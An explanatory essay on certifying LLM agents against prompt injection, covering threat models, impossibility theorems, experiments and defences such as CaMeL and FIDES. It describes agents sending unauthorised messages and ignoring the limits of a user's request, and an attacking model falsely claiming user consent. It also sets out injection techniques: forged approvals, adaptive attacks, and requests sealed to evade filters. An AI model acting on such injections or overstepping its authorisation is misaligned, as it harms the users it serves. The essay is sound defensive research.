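# Can a certificate credibly claim resistance to open-ended attacks such as prompt injection?

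## What a certificate claims, and what makes an attack class open-ended

A certificate is an assessor's formal statement that a product, system or organisation meets stated requirements. Buyers and regulators rely on certificates when they cannot examine something themselves, and in computing they cover devices such as payment terminals and smart meters. Companies now also seek certificates for systems built on language models. These systems are open to prompt injection, an attack in which text makes the model act against the wishes of the person it works for. Any wording might work, so no assessor can test every possibility. Whether a certificate can credibly claim resistance depends on what kind of claim it makes and why this attack is harder to rule out than older ones.

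Certification terminology comes from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard that defines certification as third-party attestation. Someone independent of the supplier issues a statement that the product fulfils specified requirements, which can be any stated needs or expectations, detailed or general. The statement has a scope and carries no legal guarantee by itself. The definition doesn't mention attackers, so a certificate can truthfully cover requirements unrelated to security, such as the colour of a lock.

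The recitals to the European Union's *Cybersecurity Act* (2019) state that certification "cannot guarantee per se" that a product is secure. A certificate under the Act attests that somebody tested the product and found that it meets requirements set out elsewhere. Under the Common Criteria, the rulebook that the European Union uses for payment terminals and similar devices, assessors judge a product against its security target, a document that defines the security problem the product should address. Two certified products may therefore have met quite different targets.

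Machine-learning researchers use the word differently: when they call a defence for an image classifier "certified", they have proved a theorem about it. Suppose an attacker can change every pixel of an image x by at most some small amount ε, for instance 8/255 of the brightness range. The theorem guarantees that the classifier f gives every such altered image x′ the same label as the original, so f(x′) = f(x). This is a robustness certificate, and it needs no assessor because anyone can check the calculation. The proof relies on the limit on how much the input can change. According to *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), researchers working on language models almost always leave the space of attacks unbounded. An assessor may cite a theorem as evidence, but a buyer who sees "certified robust" on a product has to ask which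 meaning the seller intends.

### Four claims about one assistant

Suppose a company wants a certificate for an agent, a language model that can call tools. The agent reads a user's email and can send messages and approve refunds for the user. An assessor could sign any of four statements about it.

| Claim | What the assessor does | What would prove the claim false |
|---|---|---|
| Controls are in place | Checks that the company logs every action and has a person confirm large refunds | A missing log or a skipped confirmation |
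| Listed attacks failed | Sends 500 hostile emails from a fixed set and counts the refunds | A refund when someone repeats the same test |
| An attack costs at least so much | Hires skilled testers for a stated time and budget | A cheaper success |
| No attacker within a threat model can succeed | Checks a proof, and checks that the product matches what the proof describes | Any success within the threat model |

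A threat model is a statement of what the attacker can do, see and spend, and what counts as success. If a thief emptied the refund account the day after the audit, the claim about controls would still be true. The claim about listed attacks would also still be true if he wrote his own email instead of using a listed one.

The three assurance levels in the European Act fall in the upper part of this table, and none of them requires a proof. At "basic", the assessor at least reviews the technical documentation. At "substantial", the assessor also checks that the security functions match it. Only "high" requires tests of resistance to elaborate attacks by people with significant skills and resources, which give evidence of how much effort an attack takes.

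People are most likely to read too much into the claim about listed attacks. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026), a set of security tests for agents, notes that an observed violation establishes that the system is insecure in the game tested, but that observing no violations certifies nothing about the broader property.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

The term prompt injection dates from 2022. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, distinguish direct from indirect injection. Direct injection arrives in the user's own turn, as when a stranger persuades the user to paste in a passage that carries hidden instructions. Indirect injection arrives in content the agent reads while it works, such as a web page or a tool result. For example, a job applicant might hide a line in a CV telling the recruiter's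 screening system to approve the application. The email assistant is exposed to indirect injection because its job is to read email, and anyone who knows the user's address can send one. Such material is untrusted content, meaning anything an agent reads that an attacker may have written.

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to make the model produce something its developer has forbidden. Success is hard to define because "harmful" output has no formal definition. Early studies searched the output for telltale phrases. Later ones mostly use another language model to judge it, which Rando and colleagues criticize as circular.

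*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes the general case of prompt injection as one where the model mistakes attacker-controlled data for some other component of its context. The most familiar form is an order hidden in an email. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give an example without an order, in which an email asks for a travel refund and mentions that the department head has approved the request. If the claim of approval is false and the assistant pays, the attack has succeeded.

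### Why endless inputs are not the obstacle

Prompt injection is an open-ended attack class. The attacker's aim defines it, and no list, grammar or distance measure marks out the inputs that achieve that aim. There are infinitely many texts to check, but an older attack shows that this alone does not rule out a guarantee.

SQL is the language in which applications put questions to databases. A careless program looks up a customer's balance by gluing whatever the visitor typed into the middle of a query:

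`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = '[typed text]'`

A visitor can type a quotation mark, which ends the name early, and then an extra condition that is always true. The database now returns every customer's balance. This is SQL injection, and infinitely many strings will do it. Filters that look for bad strings do poorly: CISA and the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), an alert from two American agencies, describes them as brittle and often bypassed. The remedy is to write the query with a gap in it:

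`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?`

The program sends this parameterised query first, and the database parses it and fixes its structure before the typed text goes into the gap as a value. Given the hostile string, the database searches for a customer with exactly that name, quotation mark included. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a software-security foundation, says the database will tell code from data "regardless of what user input is supplied". This claim covers every input and is correct for any query written this way. The flaw persists because developers still write unparameterised queries, although the database system MySQL introduced parameterised ones in 2004.

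In *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* (2006), Su and Wassermann showed why a guarantee is possible. A grammar assigns each valid query a parse tree, which shows how its parts fit together. The user's input has stayed a value if a single node of the tree has exactly that input beneath it and the programmer permits that type of node there. Otherwise, the input has changed the structure around it, and the query is an attack. There are infinitely many such attacks, but a parser can decide whether any given query is one. They proved that their checking algorithm blocks every attack under this definition and no legitimate queries, and their implementation took about three milliseconds per query.

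The definition of an attack doesn't cover every harmful outcome. A query that deletes a needed table is not an attack if the programmer wrote it that way by mistake. OWASP also warns that an attacker can swap one legal value for another that he has no right to use. For example, a parameterised query accepts another customer's name unchanged. The guarantee protects only the query's structure, so it doesn't establish whether a user has the right to use the value he enters.

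### The same text in front of a language model

The program could instead send a language model a request for the balance of the customer whose name the visitor typed. It can still identify exactly which characters came from the visitor, and can wrap them in delimiters or label them as untrusted, but nothing forces the model to follow the label. The database fixed the structure of the query before it received the name, whereas a language model computes each next token from the whole sequence, instructions and typed text together. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, made this contrast in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, and thinks the flaw may never be fully mitigated.

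Alpay and Alpay make the same point in terms of the model's arithmetic. Attention weights determine how much each token influences the others. A delimiter adds a few tokens to the input but does not force the influence of the untrusted tokens to zero. So delimiters often lower the rate of successful attacks, but nobody can derive a bound from their presence. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) goes further and offers a proof that perfect prevention is impossible in models that map instructions and data into one vector space with no enforced separation. This leaves room for designs that enforce the separation outside the model, of which CaMeL is the best known.

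Narisetty and colleagues say the difference arises because SQL has a grammar that separates code from data and natural language has none. This is nearly right, though English does have a grammar, and a parser can usually pick out an imperative sentence. But "please send the report to Anna" is an imperative whether the user or a stranger wrote it, and grammar does not determine whose requests the assistant should carry out.

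The assistant also couldn't treat every email as an inert value, like the name in the gap. A user who asks it to deal with the morning's refund requests wants it to act on what the emails contain. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) call such jobs context-dependent tasks. They criticise existing benchmarks for largely leaving these tasks out, which makes defences that work by ignoring the content look better than they are.

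### Building a statement about every attacker

Parsing is one way to cover infinitely many inputs. Cryptographers use another, and routinely make claims about every attacker without describing a single attack. To do this, they specify an interface, a winning condition and a resource limit. The interface fixes what the attacker can see and change. The winning condition defines success so that a referee could decide whether it has happened. The resource limit caps the attacker's time, attempts or money. They then claim that any attacker who uses only this interface and stays within this limit wins with probability at most ε.

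Alpay and Alpay write such a statement for agents. Hold the system's instructions, the user's request and the policy fixed, and let the attacker compose the untrusted content. A function called Bad returns 1 when the agent's output violates the policy. The agent has the property if, for all efficient attackers,

|Pr[Bad = 1 with the attacker's text] − Pr[Bad = 1 with harmless text]| ≤ ε

whenever the two texts carry the same permitted information. "Efficient" is the resource limit. The subtraction removes mistakes that the agent would have made anyway. The clause about permitted information lets the assistant's summary of an email depend on what the email contains, while the chance of a forbidden refund must stay almost the same whoever wrote it.

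| System | Interface | Winning condition | Resource limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameterised query | Text in one field | The text changes the structure of the query | None needed |
| Image classifier with a robustness certificate | Pixel changes up to ε | The label changes | None needed |
| Email assistant | Any email to the user | The assistant acts against the user's wishes | Number of emails, time, money |

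The assistant's interface is not hard to specify. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training models to ignore injections, lets the attacker control the output of one or more tools but not see the system prompt, the user's request or the model's parameters. *CoER* (2026), which trains attacker and defender against each other, lets the attacker write once at each configured place in the tool results and see what the agent has done so far. The attacker in *RAISED* is much weaker because it has to choose its text independently of the defended model, and a certificate that assumed such a weak attacker would be worth little. Still, both descriptions are exact, and an assessor could adopt either.

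A resource limit, such as a thousand emails or a month of work, is also easy to state, but it is much harder to show that the limit protects anything. Cryptographers can rely on mathematical problems they believe to be hard, but nobody has tied persuading a language model to such a problem. This leaves a gap in the proof, though the statement itself is still clear.

Prompt injection lacks a winning condition. A certificate of resistance to it has to cover whatever goal any attacker may have, and a referee cannot compute "acts against the user's wishes" from the record. Rando and colleagues count a clear goal among the things that set injection apart from jailbreaks, since a tester can see whether, for example, an unauthorised email went out. They are right about tests, where the tester has picked the goal.

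The refund email shows why. Suppose the assistant receives two identical copies, both saying that the department head approved the refund. She did approve it in one case, but in the other she has never heard of it. The assistant issues the same refund both times, which is good service in the first case and a successful attack in the second. No function of what the assistant read and did can distinguish the two cases, because it would have to give different answers for the same input.

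An experiment by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian partly supports this. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differ in one clause, which either claims that the assistant already has authority to act or is neutral. Two widely used injection detectors, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, had to distinguish the versions using only the email, and scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The design partly guarantees this result, because the emails avoid the vocabulary that such detectors learn to spot, and whether the assistant should act depended on the user's instructions, which the detectors never saw. But real attackers can avoid that vocabulary too, and a real detector that looks only at the email also lacks the user's instructions.

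An assessor can avoid this problem by choosing a narrower condition. "The assistant approves a refund that has no matching entry in the approvals register" is decidable for every email anyone could write, because it brings the missing fact into the record. Alpay and Alpay do something similar in their tests, where the attacker wins if the output contains a planted marker or names a blocked action. They acknowledge that these tests would miss a paraphrased secret. Each narrower condition gives a statement that somebody could prove or refute, but it also leaves out some successful attacks. A certificate based on the approvals register would cover the forged approval, but not an email that leads the assistant to write a misleading summary, after which the department head enters the approval herself.

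## The view that no certificate can claim resistance

Narrowing the winning condition excludes some successful attacks, and attackers can switch to those. Some security officials, developers and researchers conclude that nobody should claim a system resists prompt injection. Their best-known statements are about products, not certificates, but an assessor who certified resistance would be making the same claim.

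### What security agencies and OpenAI have said

In December 2025, David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised buyers to look for suppliers who understand how their product reduces the risk, and to "beware any that claim they can 'stop' prompt injection". He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can usually fix one by making it check who authorized each request. David C argues that they can't fix this flaw in a language model, so some risk will remain whichever product the buyer chooses. A buyer who can't tolerate that risk may have to do the job without a language model.

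He passes on a suggestion that, to contain the damage, a model reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges. A stranger can't issue refunds, so an assistant reading a stranger's email couldn't either, which would make it nearly useless for handling refund requests. According to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*, the person who suggested this acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

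The NCSC has maintained this position. In May 2026 it joined five agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States in writing the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The six agencies wrote that gaps in current testing make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible", and that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They blame immature test methods, whose results can shift with small changes of wording and only partly reflect real use. They ask researchers to develop better methods, which suggests they don't think validation is impossible in principle. In August the NCSC published interim advice after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions. It told organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model or an agent framework, as Infosecurity Magazine's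 *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports.

OpenAI, which sells an agent that operates a web browser for its user, takes a similar public position. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In the company's own demonstration, a planted email made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI benefits commercially when customers trust its agents, so the admission deserves some weight, although it also protects the company when an attack succeeds.

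OpenAI gave a fuller reason the following March in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu write that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble the tricks used to deceive people, so detecting them is the same problem as detecting lies, "often without necessary context". They recommend designing systems so that a successful deception does limited harm.

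Developers have made progress since. In July 2026 OpenAI described GPT-Red, a model that it trained to attack its other models and then used in their training. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models trained this way, had six times fewer failures on the company's hardest benchmark for direct injection. This progress is consistent with the December statement, which predicted that the risk would fall but that the problem would not be fully solved. The email assistant is mainly exposed to indirect injection, which this benchmark doesn't measure.

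### The theorem about two identical emails

These statements are predictions by informed people. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian offer a proof, which starts from the refund email that says the request "has been approved by the department head".

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian borrow their framework from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, whether sharing information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and under what authority it is shared. They apply the same test to an agent's actions. An attacker succeeds by supplying a false value for one of these factors, such as an approval nobody gave, that would make the action appropriate if it were true.

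Take the two identical refund emails again, and call the honest situation w⁺ and the forged one w⁻. The assistant should pay only in w⁺. It first carries out whatever checks it has. It then holds an observation O, which includes the email, its memory, the history of the conversation and the results of the checks. Suppose that the observation is the same in both situations:

O(w⁺) = O(w⁻) = o

The assistant may decide partly by chance, but its decision can depend only on what it has observed. So it pays with the same probability in both situations:

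P(pay | o) = q

Paying in w⁻ is a successful attack, so attacks succeed at rate q. Refusing in w⁺ fails an honest employee, so honest requests fail at rate 1 − q. Because the two error rates add up to 1, the larger is at least one half.

With q = 0.3, the assistant pays 30 of every 100 forged requests and refuses 70 of every 100 honest ones. If its developer makes it more suspicious and q falls to 0.05, it pays only 5 forged requests but refuses 95 honest ones. An assistant that doesn't decide by chance has a q of 0 or 1, so it always gets one of the two situations wrong.

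The proof holds however capable the model is, because even a more capable assistant would see the same information in both cases. A human clerk who had only the email could not tell the cases apart either. Companies still let clerks handle refunds because a clerk can call the department head to check.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state explicitly that they don't prove that an indistinguishable pair exists in every deployment. Whether one exists depends on what the agent can verify, what the attacker controls and which norm decides what is appropriate. For example, if the assistant can look up the approvals register, it finds an entry for the honest request and none for the forged one. An assistant that pays only when it finds an entry then gets both cases right. But the register is now part of the trusted base, the parts of a system that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold, and an attacker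 who can write false entries can make the two requests indistinguishable again.

They answer that attackers can invent unlimited contexts, while each check covers only some of them. They add the corollary that if every available set of checks leaves at least one action with an indistinguishable pair, every policy errs somewhere. They don't prove that this condition holds, but argue for it informally. In one of their examples, an email asks the assistant to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday and the company may lose the account, and no register records how impatient a client is. Their argument is convincing for an assistant that handles whatever arrives in an inbox, but much less so for one that only approves refunds, because an assessor can go through its few actions and ask which record would settle each.

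The theorem also allows q = 0. An assistant that never pays on the basis of an email alone resists every forged approval, and a certificate could truthfully claim this. But the assistant also refuses every honest request it can't verify, and when attacks are rare, the harm from these refusals may far exceed the benefit. If one refund email in a thousand is forged, an assistant with q = 0.3 refuses about 700 of the 999 honest requests and still has a 30% chance of paying the forger. So the theorem rules out a certificate that claims both security and full usefulness where the agent lacks the facts to tell honest requests from forged ones, but not one that claims security alone. A buyer would still need to know how much honest work the system refuses.

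### How often agents accept a false claim

Besides the test in which two detectors scored close to guessing, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian ran an adaptive attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote emails to a second copy of itself, which worked as an email assistant. The user had not authorised the assistant to send anything, so any email it sent counted as a success for the attacker. The attacker saw the assistant's system prompt and got feedback from a judge model after each attempt. It had three runs of up to fifteen attempts in each of 150 scenarios.

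The attacker succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios within 45 attempts. The fixed emails from the earlier test, sent without any tuning, succeeded in 0.67%. An assessor who used only the fixed emails would have recorded a failure rate below 1% for an assistant that this attacker nearly always defeated. Most often the attacker forged evidence of the user's consent, and the assistant treated it as an instruction from the user.

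The researchers then sent the best of these emails, unchanged, to three other models. The emails succeeded 63.3% of the time against GPT-5.4, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 92.6% against Gemini 3 Pro. An attacker therefore may not need to practise on a supplier's product before attacking it. Attacks that were meant to use only persuasion, with no forged consent, rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They succeeded 79.0% of the time against GPT-5.2, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat this figure as loose evidence because the attacking model often broke the rule and claimed that the user had agreed.

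These experiments do not demonstrate the theorem. The theorem assumes that nothing available to the agent separates the honest case from the forged one. In the experiments, the assistant could see the user's real request, which did not authorise it to send anything. A program that ignored every claim of consent inside an email would have made no mistakes. The system prompt also told the assistant to act directly without asking the user first, which removed the simplest check. The 96.7% figure measures how easily a model confuses an email's account of the user's wishes with the wishes themselves, and better training could reduce it.

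Training can also make matters worse. SecAlign is Meta's LLaMA-3.3-70B trained further to resist prompt injection. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave both models the paired emails from their detector test, with and without the false claim of authority. They combined each email with a user request that allowed only reading or one that allowed a reply. The table shows how often each model sent an email.

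| What the user allowed | Email | LLaMA-3.3-70B | SecAlign-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | Neutral | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| Reading only | Claims authority | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Replying | Neutral | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Replying | Claims authority | 97.7% | 99.8% |

When the user allowed only reading, the models should have sent no emails, but SecAlign sent them much more often than LLaMA, the model it came from. The false claim raised either model's sending rate by only three or four percentage points. Most of these emails went out because the models largely disregarded the limits of the user's request, not because of the false claim. Neither model sent any emails in response to 4,300 more familiar injections written by people. When asked to report suspicious content, LLaMA flagged 89.8% of these injections and SecAlign only 54.6%.

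Agents also overstepped with no attacker present. In 100 scenarios, a colleague's message asked for a task the user had authorised and for an external message the user had not approved. GPT-5.2 sent the external message 65 times, GPT-5.4 34 times and Claude Sonnet 4.6 six times. When the user stated that external messages needed sign-off, GPT-5.2 sent it 12 times and the other two never did. Models follow a boundary better when somebody has stated it, and an assessor also needs a stated boundary to judge them against.

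### Undecidability

An older argument is that no checker can recognise bad behaviour in general. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. In the 1980s Fred Cohen made a similar argument about computer viruses. Suppose a checker D always correctly predicts whether a program will spread. Someone can then write a program that runs D on itself and spreads only if D predicts that it won't. D is wrong about this program whichever answer it gives, so no such checker can exist.

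David Glukhov and colleagues applied this reasoning to language models in *LLM Censorship* (2023). A model can write programs, so deciding whether its output is harmful can require deciding what an arbitrary program will do.

The argument applies only to programs with no limit on their time or memory. A language model with fixed weights and a maximum output length always finishes, so a tester can find out how it responds to a particular email by running it on that email. The argument applies again when an agent can write and run its own programs.

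It also needs a checker that always answers and never errs in either direction. Engineers stopped demanding that long ago. A type checker examines a program before it runs and rejects it if, for instance, it might try to multiply a name by a number. It also rejects some programs that would have run correctly, because the faulty line is in a branch that never executes. But in a soundly designed language, no program that passes will make that kind of error. The rule that the assistant pays only refunds in the approvals register is cautious in the same way. It blocks some honest requests, and no undecidability result rules out a proof that it works.

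### The limits of filters

Undecidability concerns what a checker could do with unlimited time. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball and colleagues, 2025) considers how much computation checking takes. Its argument uses time-lock puzzles, which seal a message so that opening it takes a set amount of computation, however many machines work on it. An attacker seals a harmful request inside text that looks ordinary. The model has enough time to open the puzzle and act on the request, but a filter that must run much faster than the model lacks the time to open it and can barely tell the sealed text from harmless text.

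This proof assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure and that the filter is far faster than the model. The assumption about speed is realistic. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports breaking twelve defences, and most of the detectors among them were small classifiers. A company can avoid meeting this assumption by running a filter as powerful as the model, but that costs much more. The proof also relies on a model that the researchers construct to open such puzzles. They show that a model of this kind exists for every ordinary one, but not that any model on sale behaves this way.

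*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) deals with wrappers, programs that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. Give each prompt a score for how far it pushes the model from acceptable behaviour, and call the prompt safe if the score is below a threshold τ. The theorem has three premises:

- The wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged.
- The wrapper is continuous, so a slight change in the prompt makes only a slight change in the result.
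- The prompts form a connected space, with no gap between safe and unsafe ones.

A series of safe prompts can approach a prompt with a score of exactly τ, which is not safe. The wrapper leaves every prompt in the series unchanged, so by continuity it must also leave the prompt they approach unchanged. Under a further condition on how steeply the score rises, the wrapper leaves a whole region of prompts unsafe.

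The paper shows with counterexamples that the theorem fails if any one of these premises is dropped. Continuity is the easiest to drop, because a filter that blocks some prompts outright is not continuous. Text also consists of separate tokens, and the paper applies the theorem to it only by fitting continuous functions to discrete data. The theorem therefore covers filters that rewrite similar prompts in similar ways. It doesn't cover a filter that blocks prompts, though such a filter still has to recognise which ones to block.

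Glukhov and colleagues point out a different weakness in filters on a model's output. A user can ask for a forbidden answer in code and decode it afterwards, or ask for harmless-looking pieces and assemble them. Both methods require a model that can follow the instructions and an attacker who can recover the answer. This is a serious problem for jailbreaks, where the attacker reads the output, but it matters less for the refund, because the payment system must receive a command it can read before it moves any money.

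Output filters can work well when the forbidden output is known. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a filter checked each response for a fixed set of secret values before the user received it. It leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence in the test eventually broke. The filter compares strings, so persuading the model doesn't affect the comparison. An exact comparison can still miss a secret that the model has encoded, so the 15,000 failed attacks don't prove that the filter is secure. Someone must also list the forbidden values in advance, which is possible for passwords but not for every misleading sentence an assistant might put in a summary.

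## The view that a proof can limit what any attack achieves

A filter that compares strings works even when an attacker has fooled the model, and some researchers want to build whole agents on this principle. They assume the attacker's text will fool the model, and they prove what the program around it will still prevent. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison quotes the aim from a paper on design patterns: once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. The program around the model is ordinary software with exact rules, so a theorem about it can cover every email anyone could write.

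### The reference monitor

A reference monitor is a small trusted component that checks every action against a policy before it takes effect. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, set out the idea. A reference monitor must be impossible to bypass, impossible to tamper with, and simple enough for people to verify.

In the email assistant, the monitor would sit between the model and the payment system. The model could only submit a request, such as to pay £40 to account 1234, and the monitor would pay if the approvals register held a matching entry. A forged email might change what the model requests, but the monitor never reads the email. The proof is that every payment goes through the monitor, and the monitor pays only when it finds a matching entry, so every payment has one.

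This rule judges one action at a time, but an attacker can do harm through actions that each look permissible. For example, an assistant that is allowed to write to customers could put one customer's address in a message to another. Ruling this out requires proving a property about where information can go.

### Noninterference

The best-known property of this kind is noninterference. As SRI, the research institute where the theory was developed, defines it, one party does not interfere with another if nothing it does can influence what the other later sees. Let s₁ and s₂ be two possible values of the user's private data, let e be the attacker's email, and let View be everything the attacker receives. The assistant keeps the data secret if, for all s₁, s₂ and e,

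View(s₁, e) = View(s₂, e)

The same idea can protect the user's money. If Payments(e₁) = Payments(e₂) for any two emails e₁ and e₂, nothing an outsider writes in an email affects what the assistant pays.

Both equations are too strict for a useful assistant, because a refund request should be able to affect refunds. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, gives the example of a calendar assistant that answers emailed meeting requests with the user's free hours. An attacker can also send a meeting request, and the reply depends on the user's data, so the assistant violates noninterference by doing what the user wants. Agent designers therefore have to decide which information flows to allow, and their guarantees differ depending on what they choose.

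### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL extends a pattern that Willison proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). In that pattern, the model with tools never reads untrusted content, which is handled by a second model that has no tools.

Suppose the user asks for a £40 refund to whoever sent the latest email. The model with the tools sees only this request, and it writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python:

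```
mail = get_last_email()
account = ask_isolated_model("Which account gets the refund?", mail)
approve_refund(account, amount=40)
```

No outsider has supplied any text yet, so an attacker can't add a line to the plan or replace one tool with another.

An ordinary program, the interpreter, then runs the plan line by line. It fetches the email and passes it to the isolated model, which can only return a value of the requested type, here an account number. If the email contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox, the isolated model has no tool for doing so, and the instruction never reaches the model that wrote the plan.

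The isolated model may still return the attacker's account number. Willison (2025) acknowledged in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that his original pattern had no remedy for this. CaMeL addresses it by labeling every value. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT* that the labels record where a value came from and who may read it. The account number comes from the email, so it inherits the email's "untrusted" label.

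Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that allows or denies the call after examining it, its arguments and their labels. A policy for refunds might require that the account number come from the company's own customer records. The interpreter would then refuse this payment or ask the user to confirm it. Schneier (2025), in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, credits CaMeL with boundaries that hold even if an attacker compromises one of its AI components.

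The protection depends heavily on the policies. Without a policy for refunds, the plan above would pay the attacker. The CaMeL paper says prompt injection is not yet solved, partly because users have to write and maintain these policies. The labels also don't stop a false statement in an email from reaching the user in a summary.

The CaMeL paper argues for its guarantees from the design but doesn't prove them. Nikolaou and colleagues add a proof about each plan. Their system translates the plan into a finite-state machine, a map of every point the program can reach, and a model checker then tests a rule along every path. One of their rules forbids any call that sends money when untrusted data has influenced the recipient or the amount. The system assumes a loop may stop after any number of rounds, so the check covers every possible run but also rejects some safe plans. If a plan fails, the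 checker returns a path that breaks the rule, which the model can use to write a better plan. The check happens before the agent calls any tool. The proof covers only the plan, so the interpreter that runs it could still have faults.

### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design that lets the model plan as it goes. FIDES labels each item of data as trusted or untrusted and lists who may read it. When the agent combines two items, the result is untrusted if either item was, and only people on both lists may read it. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read an invoice, and Ben, Carla and Dan may read a contract, then only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

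FIDES checks tool calls against two rules. A consequential call may go ahead only if no untrusted data influenced it. A call that sends data out may go ahead only if every recipient is allowed to read the data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) calls this second rule permitted flow. This rule doesn't stop an injection from triggering a call, but it limits what the call can reveal.

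If the planning model read each email directly, everything it did afterwards would count as untrusted, and one newsletter would disable the assistant. FIDES avoids this by storing such content in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the name to a tool, or have an isolated model answer a question about the content in a fixed format. The format becomes part of the label. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so a policy may let it influence a consequential tool call. Whether one bit is harmless depends on the question, because an attacker who controls the answer to "Should I pay this refund?" can get the refund paid.

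For confidentiality, Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy, a property weaker than noninterference. It holds if the sequence of tool calls that the agent makes, held fixed, would have the same visible effects whatever the secret data were. An assistant that copies a salary into a public message violates it. But an assistant can satisfy it while writing to one supplier if the budget exceeds a million pounds and to another if it doesn't, as long as neither message contains anything secret. Anyone who sees which supplier got the message still learns something about the budget. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because enforcing noninterference would essentially mean forbidding every publicly visible call after the agent had read anything secret.

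### A calculus with a noninterference theorem

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, show that information can also escape when the designers meant to track it. They found a leak in CaMeL's interpreter caused by code that doesn't run. For example, a program might first set a flag to "rich" and clear it only if the account balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the line that clears the flag. CaMeL raises a variable's label only when a line that changes the variable runs, so the flag keeps its public label even though it now reveals the balance. The agent may then send an email that depends on the flag.

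Another leak was outside the interpreter, in a loop of ordinary Python that retries failed plans. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit of it. Because the loop doesn't track these bits, an attacker who gets the agent to retry often enough can extract the whole secret.

Their alternative is LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. It extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language made of functions, with commands to prompt a model, copy or clear a conversation, and run code that the model returns. Every value and every conversation has a label. If a program tries to write to a public conversation only when some secret is true, the interpreter stops the run, because the presence of the message would reveal the secret.

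Garby and colleagues prove noninterference for every program in this language, including programs that a model writes while the agent is running. The theorem has to allow for chance, since a model may answer the same prompt differently each time, and it makes an exception for whether a program finishes. Two starting states that differ only in secrets must produce compatible lists of how often each visible result occurs. Two lists are compatible if some third list has frequencies at least as high as both for every result and still adds up to no more than 100%.

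| Starting state | Public result "yes" | Public result "no" | Never finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret A | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Secret B | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Highest of each | 60% | 40% | |

In this example the highest frequencies add up to exactly 100%, which the theorem allows. If "yes" had occurred in 70% of runs with secret A, the sum would have been 110%, which the theorem rules out. A further result limits what an observer can learn. The statistical distance between the two lists is at most the average share of runs that never finish, which is 10% here. For programs that always finish, the distance is zero and noninterference is exact.

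Agents sometimes have to act on untrusted content, so the language has a command, *endorse*, that relabels it as trusted. An assistant might endorse the category of an incoming email after restricting it to eight known values, which lets the attacker influence at most three bits. A second theorem shows that the confidentiality guarantee holds however the attacker writes the untrusted input and however the program endorses it. But endorsement gives up the protection of the action itself. In tests on simulated banking tasks, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay as a file instructed, the attacker had replaced the file's contents, and the agent's plan had endorsed them.

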